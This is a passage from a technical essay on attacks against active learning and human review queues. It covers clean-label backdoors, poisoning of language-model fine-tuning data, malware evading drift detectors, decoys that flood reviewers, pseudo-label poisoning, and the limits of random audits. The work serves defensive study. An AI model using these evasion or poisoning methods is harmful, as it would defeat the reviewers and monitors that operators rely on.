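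SageMaker's default rule selected every triggered image for labeling. Of these, 98.1% were labeled correctly, as the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% of clean images. The other four triggered images, all of crayfish, were labeled "unsure".

The selection result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had designed the triggers to pass a margin threshold of 0.3, which is stricter than the default of 0.5. The labelling result is more informative, but the task was easy, since a worker can recognise a Rottweiler through a lot of noise when the alternatives are a crayfish and an owl. The workers labelled the images correctly, but they may still have noticed something odd, because nobody told them to look for tampering or asked whether any images looked strange. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the workers' labels, and relied on their earlier simulations for that step.

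SageMaker can also skip human review and train on the model's own labels for images the model is confident about. The researchers suggest that an attacker could design a trigger that makes the model confidently give the target label, which would then enter training as a pseudo-label.

### An attacker who can read the model's weights

ALA, the attack in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, assumes much more access. The attacker can read the model's weights just before the model selects images for review, and so can tune the triggered images using the model's exact uncertainty. These images all come from the target class, and the triggers come from earlier research.

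The learner requests labels for 10% of the pool over ten rounds, and the attacker controls 0.5% or 1% of the pool. The table compares selection by entropy with random selection when the attacker controls 1%. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of clothes. The "wave" trigger is a faint ripple across the whole image, and the "patch" trigger is a small local mark.

| Images | Trigger | Attack images selected, entropy / random | Backdoor success, entropy / random |
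|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Wave | 86% / 11% | 94% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wave | 74% / 9% | 48% / 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wave | 80% / 10% | 34% / 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 74% / 9% | 34% / 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Patch | 62% / 8% | 22% / 13% |
| SVHN | Patch | 67% / 11% | 10% / 10% |

A success rate of about 10% means the backdoor has no effect, because roughly one test image in ten belongs to the target class anyway.

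The paper's headline 94% success rate comes from SVHN, where the wave trigger already worked 84% of the time under random selection. Exploiting the selection rule made a much bigger difference on CIFAR-10, where it raised success from 20% to 48%. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the SVHN pool with the patch trigger, the learner selected every patched image but still did not learn the trigger.

The attack also depended on the exact selection rule. ALA raises entropy. When the learner selected images by margin instead, it picked only 27% of the attack images in the CIFAR-10 wave test, and the backdoor worked 38% of the time.

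### What ALA takes for granted

The attacker poisoned 1% of the pool, the same share that was labelled in each round. On SVHN with the wave trigger, the first round picked 86% of the attack images, so about 86% of the first labelled batch came from the attacker. All of those images showed the same digit, which an annotator would probably have found odd.

No annotators took part, and the labels came from the original datasets, although the paper describes the attack as undetectable to annotators. The wave had an amplitude of 50, about a fifth of the usual 0 to 255 brightness range, so people might well have seen it.

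The pool was also unusual because the researchers imitated a change in the data by corrupting each image with effects such as noise or blur until the model misclassified it. Even after retraining, the model classified only about 50% to 65% of the clean images correctly. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A model this inaccurate may learn triggers more easily than a good one. But in an ordinary stream, the model would be confident about most legitimate cases, so reviewers would be more likely to see the attacker's uncertain ones.

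ALA needs access to the target model's weights. When the attacker prepared the images on a different model, even with standard techniques for transferring attacks between models, the rates of image selection and attack success both fell to about what random selection would give. Two equally accurate models can assign high uncertainty to different images. Double-Cross avoids this problem by querying the target model itself. Keeping the weights secret stops ALA, but to guard against Double-Cross, an operator also has to watch for customers who send hundreds of thousands of queries.

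Nearly all the ALA attack images that the uncertainty rules ever picked were picked in the first round. The paper suggests that retraining moved the decision boundary and made the model less uncertain about the remaining ones. An operator might be able to use this as a defence by labelling a small random batch first, retraining, and only then selecting by uncertainty, but the paper did not test that.

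An attacker who could alter images after the learner selected them would avoid these difficulties. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found that this consistently worked better than altering them beforehand, but noted that real attackers rarely have such control. Even with that control, the success of attacks with correct labels depended heavily on how many poisoned images entered each round, and the learner sometimes selected few images of the target class.

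### Why filtering out unusual cases is a poor defence

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the obvious defence, discarding strange images before anyone labels them, conflicts with the purpose of active learning, because the cases that look anomalous are also the ones from which the model learns something new. A new style of advertisement or a new family of malware looks strange the first time it appears.

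Suppose the operator gives every case a strangeness score, sends cases above $a$ for review, and discards those above $b$. Nothing gets reviewed unless $b$ is higher than $a$. In that case, the attacker aims for scores between the two, and the operator never learns from honest cases that score above $b$.

A filter would have to measure something that differs between triggered cases and new ones. One candidate is the repetition of a pattern across unrelated images, but a new phone camera could also leave the same mark on thousands of unrelated photographs. Filters for language-model training data have a similar problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that quality scores for harmful examples that look benign overlap heavily with those for ordinary data, so filtering out the harmful examples also removes useful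 ones.

Operators could instead teach annotators what to look for. Some Double-Cross triggers are visible when a person zooms in, but they are hard to describe because the attacker can change the pattern as soon as the instructions go out.

### Training that ignores faint patterns

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence, adversarially robust training, which teaches a model to give the same answer despite small disturbances to an image. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate from more than 60% to between 15% and 23%, depending on the strength of the trigger. The researchers expected that more computing time would raise the 23% figure by up to ten percentage points.

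Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 90%, and the published robust models for ImageNet lost at least 20 percentage points. Robust training also protects only against disturbances up to a chosen size. A stronger trigger can exceed that size, although the stronger triggers were somewhat visible to people.

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* recommends randomising the selection rule or combining several rules. Its results suggest that this would help in some cases. Random selection picked only about a tenth of the attack images, which kept the backdoor weak on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, where the wave was very easy to learn.

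### Discarding what the model learns too easily

A more promising approach is to examine how the model learns from each case once it is labelled. Models usually learn a trigger quickly, because it is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label. *DLP* (2024) used this to design a defence, partly inspired by active learning, which assumes that the most predictable training examples are poisoned and the most difficult ones are clean.

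Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, developed a similar idea further. Their method trains a model on all the data and records its uncertainty about each example after every pass. If $\tilde H_t(x)$ is the entropy after pass $t$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each example gets the score

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde H_t(x).$$

The method keeps the examples with high scores and trains a new model only on those. During scoring, it also makes the model partly unlearn the uncertain examples, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones.

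In tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers usually poisoned 5% of the training images. Eight different attacks each succeeded at least 95% of the time against an unprotected model. The defence cut the success rate to 1.8% on average and left accuracy unchanged at 94.4%. One of the eight attacks used correct labels, and its success rate fell to 0.9%.

This defence keeps uncertain images, but it can still remove an attacker's images that were uncertain when they were selected for labelling. The selection rule measures uncertainty before an image has a label, while the defence measures it during training. An image can confuse the model at first and become very easy to classify once the model has learned the trigger.

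Zhao and Wressnegger tested attackers who put triggers on the images with the highest scores. After the defence, the attacks succeeded 1% to 12% of the time. The researchers left the correct-label attack out of this test because such an attack can use only images of the target class. They also did not test the defence inside an active learner, so it is unclear how well it would work against ALA or Double-Cross.

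On CIFAR-10, the defence also kept only about 55% of the examples. That matters little when labels are free, but an operator who had paid a specialist for each label would lose nearly half of them. The researchers came closest to testing this situation when they poisoned a dataset whose less informative half had already been removed. The defence then kept about 76% of the examples and held the attacks' success to between 1% and 4%, but accuracy fell by one to two points. The defence also needs many passes over the data, whereas the learner in the Double-Cross experiments used each attack image only once, which leaves no record of how quickly it learned that image.

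### Triggers in text

A trigger is harder to hide in text, because annotators read the words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a language model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, such as that Quito is the capital of Peru. To plant this backdoor, the attacker needs training examples with wrong answers, and a careful reviewer would reject them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors with correct labels as more difficult in text and underexplored.

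*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack that comes closer to one that could get past a reviewer. The attacker pairs the trigger with a harmless, cooperative reply, and after about 50 such examples the trigger makes the model produce unsafe answers. Someone who checked only the replies would see nothing harmful. The paper distinguishes this from a clean-label attack because the attacker replaces the original reply.

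Zhao and Wressnegger also tested their defence on BERT, an older language model, which they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. After the defence, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7% of the time when it was a type of sentence structure, which is harder to spot.

For newer models, the percentage of poisoned training examples can be a misleading measure of risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of different sizes and found that an attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data therefore protects a model less than the drop in percentage suggests.

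An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples enter the training data. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a fixed number of poisoned examples, and the attack's success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the set they used. Their attacks did not rely on correct labels, and the examples went straight into the training data. In an active learner, the selection rule would determine which of the attacker's examples the model trained on, and these could be a weak set or a strong one.

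## Keeping harmful cases away from reviewers

A backdoor attacker needs reviewers to label the files that carry the trigger, but someone spreading working malware wants to keep it away from reviewers. An analyst who examines the file will block it, and the next version of the detector will train on it. The malware therefore has to get past the classifier and stay out of the review queue. To keep it out of the queue, the attacker can make it look ordinary or send other files that look stranger.

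### How a malware detector stays current

Malware classifiers go out of date quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year's worth of apps. Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most malware and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Operators usually retrain every month, after analysts label the $k$ files that the selection rule ranks highest. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) says that modern systems can also reject a classifier's verdict on a risky file and pass the file to an analyst.

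Chen and colleagues' system uses a neural network that places similar apps close together. For each new app, it finds the nearest labelled apps and measures how much their labels conflict with the model's prediction. Analysts label the apps with the most conflict. With 50 labels a month, about 1% of all apps, the system averaged an F1 score of 0.89 on apps from 2013 to 2018. An ordinary neural network with uncertainty sampling needed 400 labels a month to do as well.

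The researchers simulated human analysts with the labels that VirusTotal's antivirus engines had settled on by the time of the study, so the experiment did not account for backlogs or fatigue.

A classifier can keep missing a malware family if its selection rule never sends those files to reviewers. In June 2014, both Chen and colleagues' system and the best older one, a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, misclassified every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor. Chen and colleagues' system sent some Mecor samples for review, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The older system never selected any, presumably because it classified them as harmless with fairly high confidence, and its performance stayed poor for the rest of the year.

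Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker could submit apps designed to rank high for review, let analysts label them correctly, and slowly shift the decision boundary until other malware got through. They considered every published active learning scheme vulnerable to this, including their own, and called defending against it an open problem. Updating last month's model worked better for them than training a new one from scratch, because the newest labelled apps produce the largest errors and so change the model most. This may also help an attacker, whose newly labelled apps would get the same extra influence.

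Progress since then has been slow. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) named poisoning as a concern and cited evidence that active learning can also help against it, but left deliberate attacks out of scope. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026) observed that continual-learning methods, including the best one for adapting with few labels, did not account for adversarial robustness. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) still describes retraining as a new attack surface, especially when the files come from external threat feeds.

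### How CADE and Transcendent score a file

CADE and Transcendent, two drift detectors for malware, differ in how they measure a file's strangeness. CADE trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the file from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also moves files of the same class closer together and files of different classes further apart. The centre of each class is the average position of its training files.

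Let $d_i$ be a new file's distance from the centre of class $i$, and $m_i$ the median distance for that class's training files. As Yang and colleagues give it, the file's anomaly score for the class is

$$A_i=\frac{|d_i-m_i|}{b\,m_i},$$

where $b$ is a constant. The overall score is the lowest $A_i$ across the classes, and analysts get the files with the highest overall scores. Take $b=1$ and suppose that benign training files typically lie 0.2 from their centre. A file 1.0 from that centre gets a benign anomaly score of 4, and one at 0.25 gets 0.25. The second file will rank near the bottom of the queue even if it is malware.

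Transcendent measures distance from a boundary instead of a centre. It takes the internal representation of a neural network, which can be the classifier itself or an autoencoder like CADE's, and fits a flat boundary between benign files and malware. The further a file lies on a class's side, the more typical of that class it counts as. Let $p_i$ be the share of class $i$'s training files that are no more typical of the class than the new file. If the model puts the file in class $c$, its score is

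$$p_c\,\Big(1-\max_{j\neq c}p_j\Big).$$

Researchers call $p_c$ the credibility and the other factor the confidence. Here, the files with the lowest scores go to analysts. Suppose the model calls a file benign. If 80% of benign training files are no more typical than this one and $p$ for malware is 0.01, the score is about 0.79. If the file is instead just on the benign side of the decision boundary, with a credibility of 0.03 and a $p$ of 0.02 for malware, the score is about 0.03 and an analyst will probably see it.

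A very unusual file far on the benign side of the boundary can therefore get high scores from both CADE and Transcendent, but only the high CADE score sends it for review.

Chen and colleagues compared these scores as selection rules with no attacker present. The table gives the share of malware each system missed.

| Selection rule and classifier | Apps from 2013–2018, 50 / 200 labels a month | Apps from 2020–2021, 50 / 200 labels a month |
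|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling, linear | 16.9% / 14.1% | 48.8% / 40.3% |
| CADE, linear | 36.1% / 21.7% | 62.0% / 51.3% |
| Transcendent, linear | 18.7% / 18.0% | 47.2% / 38.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 15.2% / 9.4% | 27.7% / 27.7% |

CADE improved much more when the researchers paired it with a neural network that used the autoencoder's output. But they found that when about 90% of apps are benign, as in their data, CADE's kind of training often places new malware families among the benign apps. About half the samples of one new family, Admogo, ended up inside or near the benign region, so they would rank low for review without any effort by the malware's author.

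### Making malware look ordinary

Yang and colleagues' August 2026 study was, to their knowledge, the first to attack malware drift detectors. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier marks the malware as benign and the file stays out of the top $k$. They tested Windows files from the Bodmas collection and Android apps from AndroZoo. They trained the initial models on 22,306 Windows files and 45,489 apps, and the month under review had 6,212 files and 4,103 apps.

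In most tests $k$ was 500, which is 8% of that month's Windows files and 12% of its apps. One Android test used 200. These budgets are large compared with Chen and colleagues' 1%, and a smaller $k$ is easier to evade.

The attacker in the study knew a tenth of the benign files and a tenth of the malware in the original training set, and practised on stand-in models. To keep the malware working, the attacker could add to a file but not remove anything from it. On the Windows data, the attacker could therefore change only 17 of 2,381 features.

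Against the classifier alone, larger changes worked better. When the attack was designed on a stand-in classifier, the smallest change got 78% of the Windows malware through and the largest got all of it through. For Android malware, the range was 72% to 99%.

When the system also used CADE, the attacker's success rate fell once the changes grew past a certain size. Large changes produced combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, so the autoencoder placed those files far from the benign centre and CADE put them near the top of the queue. The choice of features also mattered. On Android, raising the limit from 50 features to 100 lowered the success rate, but allowing 200 from a wider selection raised it again because the attacker could choose more useful ones.

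Transcendent was less effective against large changes designed to fool a classifier. These changes move malware far into the region the classifier treats as benign, and Transcendent ranks files there as least in need of review. The attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation than when it used a separately trained autoencoder. A drift detector should therefore protect an operator better if it does not share the classifier's representation of the data.

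Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning. The attacker added a fixed pattern to harmless files, which received correct benign labels, and then to malware. For this to work, the harmless files must rank high enough for review to enter the training set, while malware with the same pattern must rank too low for review. They assumed that every file added at retraining came from the attacker, which made the first requirement easy to meet.

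Adding more poisoned files could reduce the attack's success when the drift detector used an autoencoder. According to the researchers, the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files apart to reconstruct each one, so the space around the benign centre fills up. Files with the attacker's pattern then move further out and look more unusual.

Their measurements only partly support this. On the Windows files, they used one autoencoder that compressed each file to 8 numbers and another that compressed it to 128. In one version of the attack, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance from the benign centre in the smaller autoencoder, from 1.15 to 2.33, but slightly reduced it in the larger one. This fits the explanation, but on the Android apps the distance grew more in the larger autoencoder, which should have had spare capacity.

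Poisoning also added little to attacks on the classifier when the changes to the malware were large. Without poisoning, the largest change already fooled the classifier every time for Windows malware and 98.9% of the time for Android malware. Poisoning helped more when the changes were small. With 50 changed features on Android, for example, it raised the success rate against the classifier from 72% to 88%.

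These results are only mildly reassuring for defenders, because an attacker can stop at a moderate change. The attacker needs some luck or practice to find the right size of change, since they can usually learn the classifier's decision on a file but not the file's position in the review queue.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found a similar trade-off for monitors that compare a classifier's scores across batches of files over time. Larger changes got more malware through but also disturbed the scores more. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and altered lists of features rather than working programs. When they penalised large changes, the disturbance fell by about 40% on one standard measure, and none of the monitors raised an alarm.

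That quiet attack can hardly have worked, though. One of the monitors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the share of files below each score before and after the attack and takes the largest difference. This was 0.018 without the penalty and 0.012 with it, so the share of malware classified as benign can have risen by at most 1.8 and 1.2 percentage points, respectively.

### Filling the queue with decoys

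An attacker can also keep malware out of the review queue without altering the malware. Suppose reviewers handle 50 cases a day, ranked by score, and the attacker sends 40 harmless decoys that outrank everything else. That leaves 10 places, so malware that would have ranked from 11th to 50th goes unreviewed. In Yang and colleagues' setting, 300 such decoys would in effect reduce $k$ from 500 to 200 for all other files.

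Hiring more reviewers helps only until the attacker responds. If the operator doubles capacity to 100 cases a day, 60 places are free, but another 50 decoys bring the number back to 10. The attacker can cancel each extra review, which takes up an analyst's time, by submitting one more strange file. Analysts label the decoys correctly, and once the model has trained on them, similar files should look less strange, so the attacker has to keep inventing new kinds. With monthly retraining, however, one kind may last for weeks. The attack also depends on the ranking, because random selection would on average give the decoys only their share of the traffic.

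The measured cases of flooding come from an older kind of intrusion detector, which compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that read the public pattern list of a popular detector, Snort, and sent packets that matched it, each setting off a false alarm. Snort's developers changed it to ignore packets that did not belong to an established connection. To set off a false alarm of this kind, an attacker then needed at least three packets instead of one, and a machine on the protected network had to reply. But some attacks need only a single packet, so Snort could not apply this rule to every pattern.

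In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) replayed a flood recorded at a hacking contest through a similar detector and got 300,741 alerts. Their companion paper, *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013), gives the length of what appears to be the same recording as 80 seconds. An analyst spending one minute on each alert would need about two and a half working years to review them all.

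They limited the rate of alerts. The detector can send alerts at a steady rate and can save a small amount of unused capacity for bursts. It drops or only counts any alerts beyond that. With a limit of one alert a second and a reserve of ten, 109 alerts from the flood got through. A limit like this can also drop the one alert that matters, which would help the attacker. The 2008 version therefore used a map of the steps in known attacks and gave each step its own allowance, so that a flood of one kind of alert could not use up the allowance for another. It let through 696 alerts. The tests measured the number of alerts and the running time, but not whether a real attack hidden in the flood would have reached an analyst.

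Reviewers can run out of attention before they run out of time. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model an attacker who sends many feints to exhaust human operators and hide real attacks. They propose highlighting selected alerts at intervals so that the others do not distract the operator, and support this with a numerical case study. *RADAMS* (2021) notes that short-term training can correct a lack of security awareness but not the limits of human attention.

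### When false alarms already fill the queue

An attacker who knows the order of review may not need decoys. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) modeled alert review as a game in which an attack succeeds if analysts inspect none of the alerts it causes. The attacker knows the defender's policy and which alerts analysts have already inspected.

The intrusion tests used recorded traffic from ten desktop computers, with its false alarms multiplied by 100 to represent a larger network. This produced about 91,800 false alarms every half hour. In one set of tests, the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts in that time. The detector, Suricata, has a built-in priority order, and the two kinds of alert in its top tier accounted for about 48,100 of the false alarms. A defender who followed that order would never reach the lower tiers. Four of the seven attacks,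 including password guessing and the Heartbleed exploit, set off only lower-tier alerts.

Following the built-in order did considerably worse than dividing inspections equally among the kinds of alert. The researchers also trained a third policy against simulated attackers. It chose inspections partly at random, adjusted for how many alerts of each kind were waiting, and cut losses by about half compared with equal division. If the defender misjudged how many attacks to expect, the trained policy's performance fell by only about 5%.

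The game does not include a detector that learns from its reviewers. An inspection stops an attack but does not change future alerts. The results therefore probably understate the harm from a missed case in a system that retrains, where the miss also deprives the model of a label it needed.

### What the model learns from unreviewed files

Systems that use pseudo-labels also train on files that nobody reviewed. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) first have experts label a few informative files, then retrain the detector. The updated detector labels the remaining files it is confident about, and the final model trains on all the labelled files. This matched the performance of training with full labels while cutting manual labelling by up to 90%, on both Windows and Android. The human labelling comes first because wrong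 pseudo-labels can spread errors from one round to the next.

A malicious file beats Yang and colleagues' test if it passes as benign and stays out of the review queue. Such a file is also likely to be a candidate for a benign pseudo-label, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. Yang and colleagues did not measure this effect because their detectors retrained only on files from the queue.

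Pseudo-labels can do serious harm even when no one attacks the training data. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, was designed to update itself using only pseudo-labels after its initial training. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that a later study tested DroidEvolver with a realistic proportion of malware and found a sudden, severe loss of performance as the detector trained on its own errors. The same study introduced an improved version, but it too deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels.

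Malware changes faster than ordinary software, so models tend to be less confident about it. A system that accepts every pseudo-label above a single confidence threshold will add plenty of benign files and too little malware to its training data. Alam and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each class and adjust both as the data change.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker could make an image classifier give a particular picture a wrong label of the attacker's choice just by adding unlabelled images to the training data. The added images changed gradually from a correctly labelled picture to the target picture. The model labelled the early images correctly, trained on those labels, extended the same label to the next images in the series, and eventually applied it to the target.

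When these images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, the attack succeeded in 43 of 64 attempts, or 67%. At 0.5%, it succeeded in 91%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, so 0.1% is only 50. Carlini notes that comparable attacks with correctly labelled examples had needed to poison 1% of the labelled data. An attacker who knew none of the labelled examples succeeded in only about half of attempts, even with 1% of the unlabelled data.

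In one comparison, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate training methods but rarely against four older ones, probably because the newer methods draw more from unlabelled data. More human labels helped in some cases. As the number of labelled images rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight on one method but stayed at seven in eight on another.

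The 0.1% figure may not apply to malware. Blending two pictures is easy, but it would be much harder to produce a series of working programs that gradually changes one program into another. Having people review the unlabelled data would stop many such attacks, but as Carlini points out, it would also remove the reason for using unlabelled data. One of Carlini's two proposed defences instead monitors how the model learns during training. It separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly, although Carlini describes the protection from the two defences as partial.

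### When only flagged cases get a label

In many systems, a case gets a label only if the model flags it as suspicious. Learning theorists call this the *apple tasting* problem. A person sorting apples learns whether one is good only by biting into it, just as a fraud or malware team learns whether a case is harmful only by reviewing it. Queues that put the most unusual files first are less one-sided, because they also include some files the model classifies as harmless, but a file the model misclassifies with high confidence still gets no label.

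The missing labels make the system look better than it is. Suppose 4,000 files arrive in a month, 400 of them malicious, and the detector flags 50, of which 45 turn out to be malware. The reviewers' records show that 90% of alarms were correct, but they omit the 355 malicious files that got through. If an attacker got another 300 past the detector, the records would not change.

One-sided feedback also corrects errors in only one direction. If a detector flags too many harmless files of some kind, reviewers label them harmless and the model learns to flag fewer. If it fails to flag harmful files of some kind, nobody reviews them and the error goes uncorrected.

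For example, suppose 30% of files of a certain kind are malicious, and the system sends such files for review as long as at least 10% of those already reviewed were malicious. Reviewers have seen two, one of them malicious. There is about a 4% chance that the next nine will all be harmless. The estimate would then fall to 1 in 11, the reviews would stop, and the system would let this kind of malware through indefinitely. An attacker can cause this deliberately with nine harmless files, much as the buyer did at the refund desk.

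Choosing more carefully which alerts to inspect does not help against attacks that trigger no alerts. Tong and colleagues started with eight kinds of attack and dropped one because it triggered no alerts in Suricata, so no inspection policy could have caught it.

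## What random checks and cautious learning rules can guarantee

Reviewing a few cases chosen at random from everything that arrives closes part of this gap, because even a case that triggers no alert then has some chance of getting a label. Learning theorists have worked out how much this helps when an adversary chooses the cases. They have also studied learners that never rule anything out for good, that certify their own predictions, or that can ask for help or decline to answer. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the labels, the attacker and the model, and most deployed systems violate some of these assumptions.

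### Ten random reviews a day

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each day and reviewers can handle 50. The 10,000 include 100 attacks that the model mistakes for ordinary traffic, and enough decoys to fill the review queue. The operator responds by drawing 10 of the 50 cases at random and leaving the other 40 to the usual ranking. Each random draw has a 1% chance of being an attack, so reviewers see 0.1 attacks a day on average. The chance that they see at least one in 30 days is

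$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

Each attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of review. On average, it takes about 1,000 attacks for a reviewer to see one, whether that takes ten days or a year. At ten attacks a day, the chance of seeing one within a month is only 26%. Random review is very unlikely to catch an attacker who needs to succeed just once, like the contractor who wanted to block a rival's bid.

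The attacker can also dilute the sample with harmless cases. Sending another 10,000 a day halves each case's chance of review and lowers the 30-day figure from 95% to 78%. The operator can prevent this by reviewing a fixed share of the traffic instead of a fixed number of cases, but then the attacker can increase the reviewers' workload by sending more cases.

All this assumes that reviewers recognise an attack when they see one. If they recognise only half, the 30-day figure again falls to 78%. If the attack consists of harmless files with a faint trigger, reviewers will label them correctly, so random checks achieve very little. Random checks would have worked well at the refund desk, because an empty box is obvious once it is open. If the clerk had opened a random one in ten of the automatically approved boxes, he would have caught the fraud after about ten empty boxes. A single refusal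 would have lowered the approval rate to 38/41, below the 95% threshold.

### Learning from labels chosen by a coin flip

*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studies how well a learner can do when it sees only a few labels and an adversary controls the sequence. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi later set out the algorithm and proofs in their textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

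The learner chooses among $N$ fixed rules, which could be 100 different settings of a spam filter. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. When a case arrives, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. It then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\varepsilon$. On heads, a reviewer labels the case, and the learner updates the weight of every rule $i$:

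$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i/\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the rule's loss on that case (0 if it was right, 1 if it was wrong) and $\eta$ sets how fast the system learns. If the coin lands tails, nothing changes.

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes up for the labels the learner never sees. The estimated loss is $\ell_i/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is

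$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0=\ell_i.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, whatever case the attacker sends. The attacker may know $\varepsilon$ and the result of every earlier coin flip, but has to commit to a case before the next flip. The operator has to choose which cases to check at random, because a fixed rule, such as checking every thousandth case or every file whose fingerprint ends in certain digits, could let the attacker work out which cases will be checked and behave well only on those.

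The drawback is variance. For a single case it is

$$\ell_i^2\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the audit example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so each attack that a reviewer finds counts as 1,000. The estimated number of missed attacks is zero on about nine days in ten and usually 1,000 on the tenth. It averages the correct 100, with a standard deviation of about 315. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to 57, and over a year to 16. A reviewer's mistakes also count 1,000 times, and a model that trains on weighted examples could swing a long way after a single one.

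### How much protection the bound gives

*Regret* is how much worse a learner does over a sequence than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If the learner expects to see $m$ labels over $n$ cases, with $\varepsilon=m/n$ and $\eta=\sqrt{2m\ln N}/n$, its expected regret is at most

$$n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the extra error rate, which depends on the number of labels, not on the volume of traffic. With 100 rules and ten random labels a day for a year, or 3,650 labels, the learner's error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the best rule's.

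This guarantee holds against an adversary, but it is almost useless in the audit example. Attacks make up 1% of the traffic, so a rule that lets every attack through has an error rate only one percentage point higher than an otherwise identical rule that stops them all. To get the bound below one point, the operator would need about 92,000 labels, which would take about five years at 50 random reviews a day.

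The bound also covers only the average outcome. The textbook gives another bound that holds with a chosen probability. At 95% confidence, that bound allows an excess error of up to 37 points for the same year of labels.

No other method can do much better in the worst case. The textbook proves this for two rules by making each label a coin flip slightly biased towards one answer or the other. If the bias is about $1/(4\sqrt m)$, $m$ labels are too few to tell its direction reliably, so any learner has an expected regret of at least $0.14\,n/\sqrt m$ on some sequence. Real labels are usually easier to predict than a nearly fair coin. If one of the rules is never wrong, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

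Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, prove that raising the probability of asking for a label when a case looks informative cannot improve the worst-case guarantee in a setting very close to a review queue. For each case, their system either answers or asks for the label, never both, so it never finds out whether an answer was right. Its answers are sets of possible labels, which should include the correct label at least as often as the operator wants. They mention safety monitoring of language models as one use, where a monitor that uses little compute handles most inputs and passes some to a person or a stronger model.

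With a learning rate $\eta$ and $|M|$ possible settings, the expected regret over $T$ cases is at most

$$\frac{\ln|M|}{\eta}+\varepsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}T.$$

The second term is the loss from asking, since the system gives no answer on the cases it asks about. The third comes from the variance of the estimates and falls as the system asks more often. Skalse and colleagues balance the terms by asking with probability $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of cases. For a million cases, this probability is 1%.

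They note that adaptive rates may still help when the sequence has structure to exploit. Uncertainty sampling depends on such structure, and an attacker who supplies the uncertain cases can remove it. But the proof assumes the attacker fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover one who watches which cases get escalated and adjusts.

### How an early error becomes permanent

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, study a learner that needs fewer labels because it eliminates candidate rules as it goes. The standard algorithm of this kind, RobustCAL, requests a label only when the remaining rules disagree about a case. It periodically deletes the rules that have done clearly worse than the best one.

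Suppose the learner has two rules left, and they differ only on attachments from new senders. If the first 20 labels for these attachments are wrong, the learner may delete the correct rule. With only one rule left, no rules disagree, so the learner never requests another label for these attachments. A learner that received every label would soon recover, because 200 correct labels would outweigh the 20 wrong ones. Dasgupta's uncertainty sampler got stuck in a similar way without an attacker.

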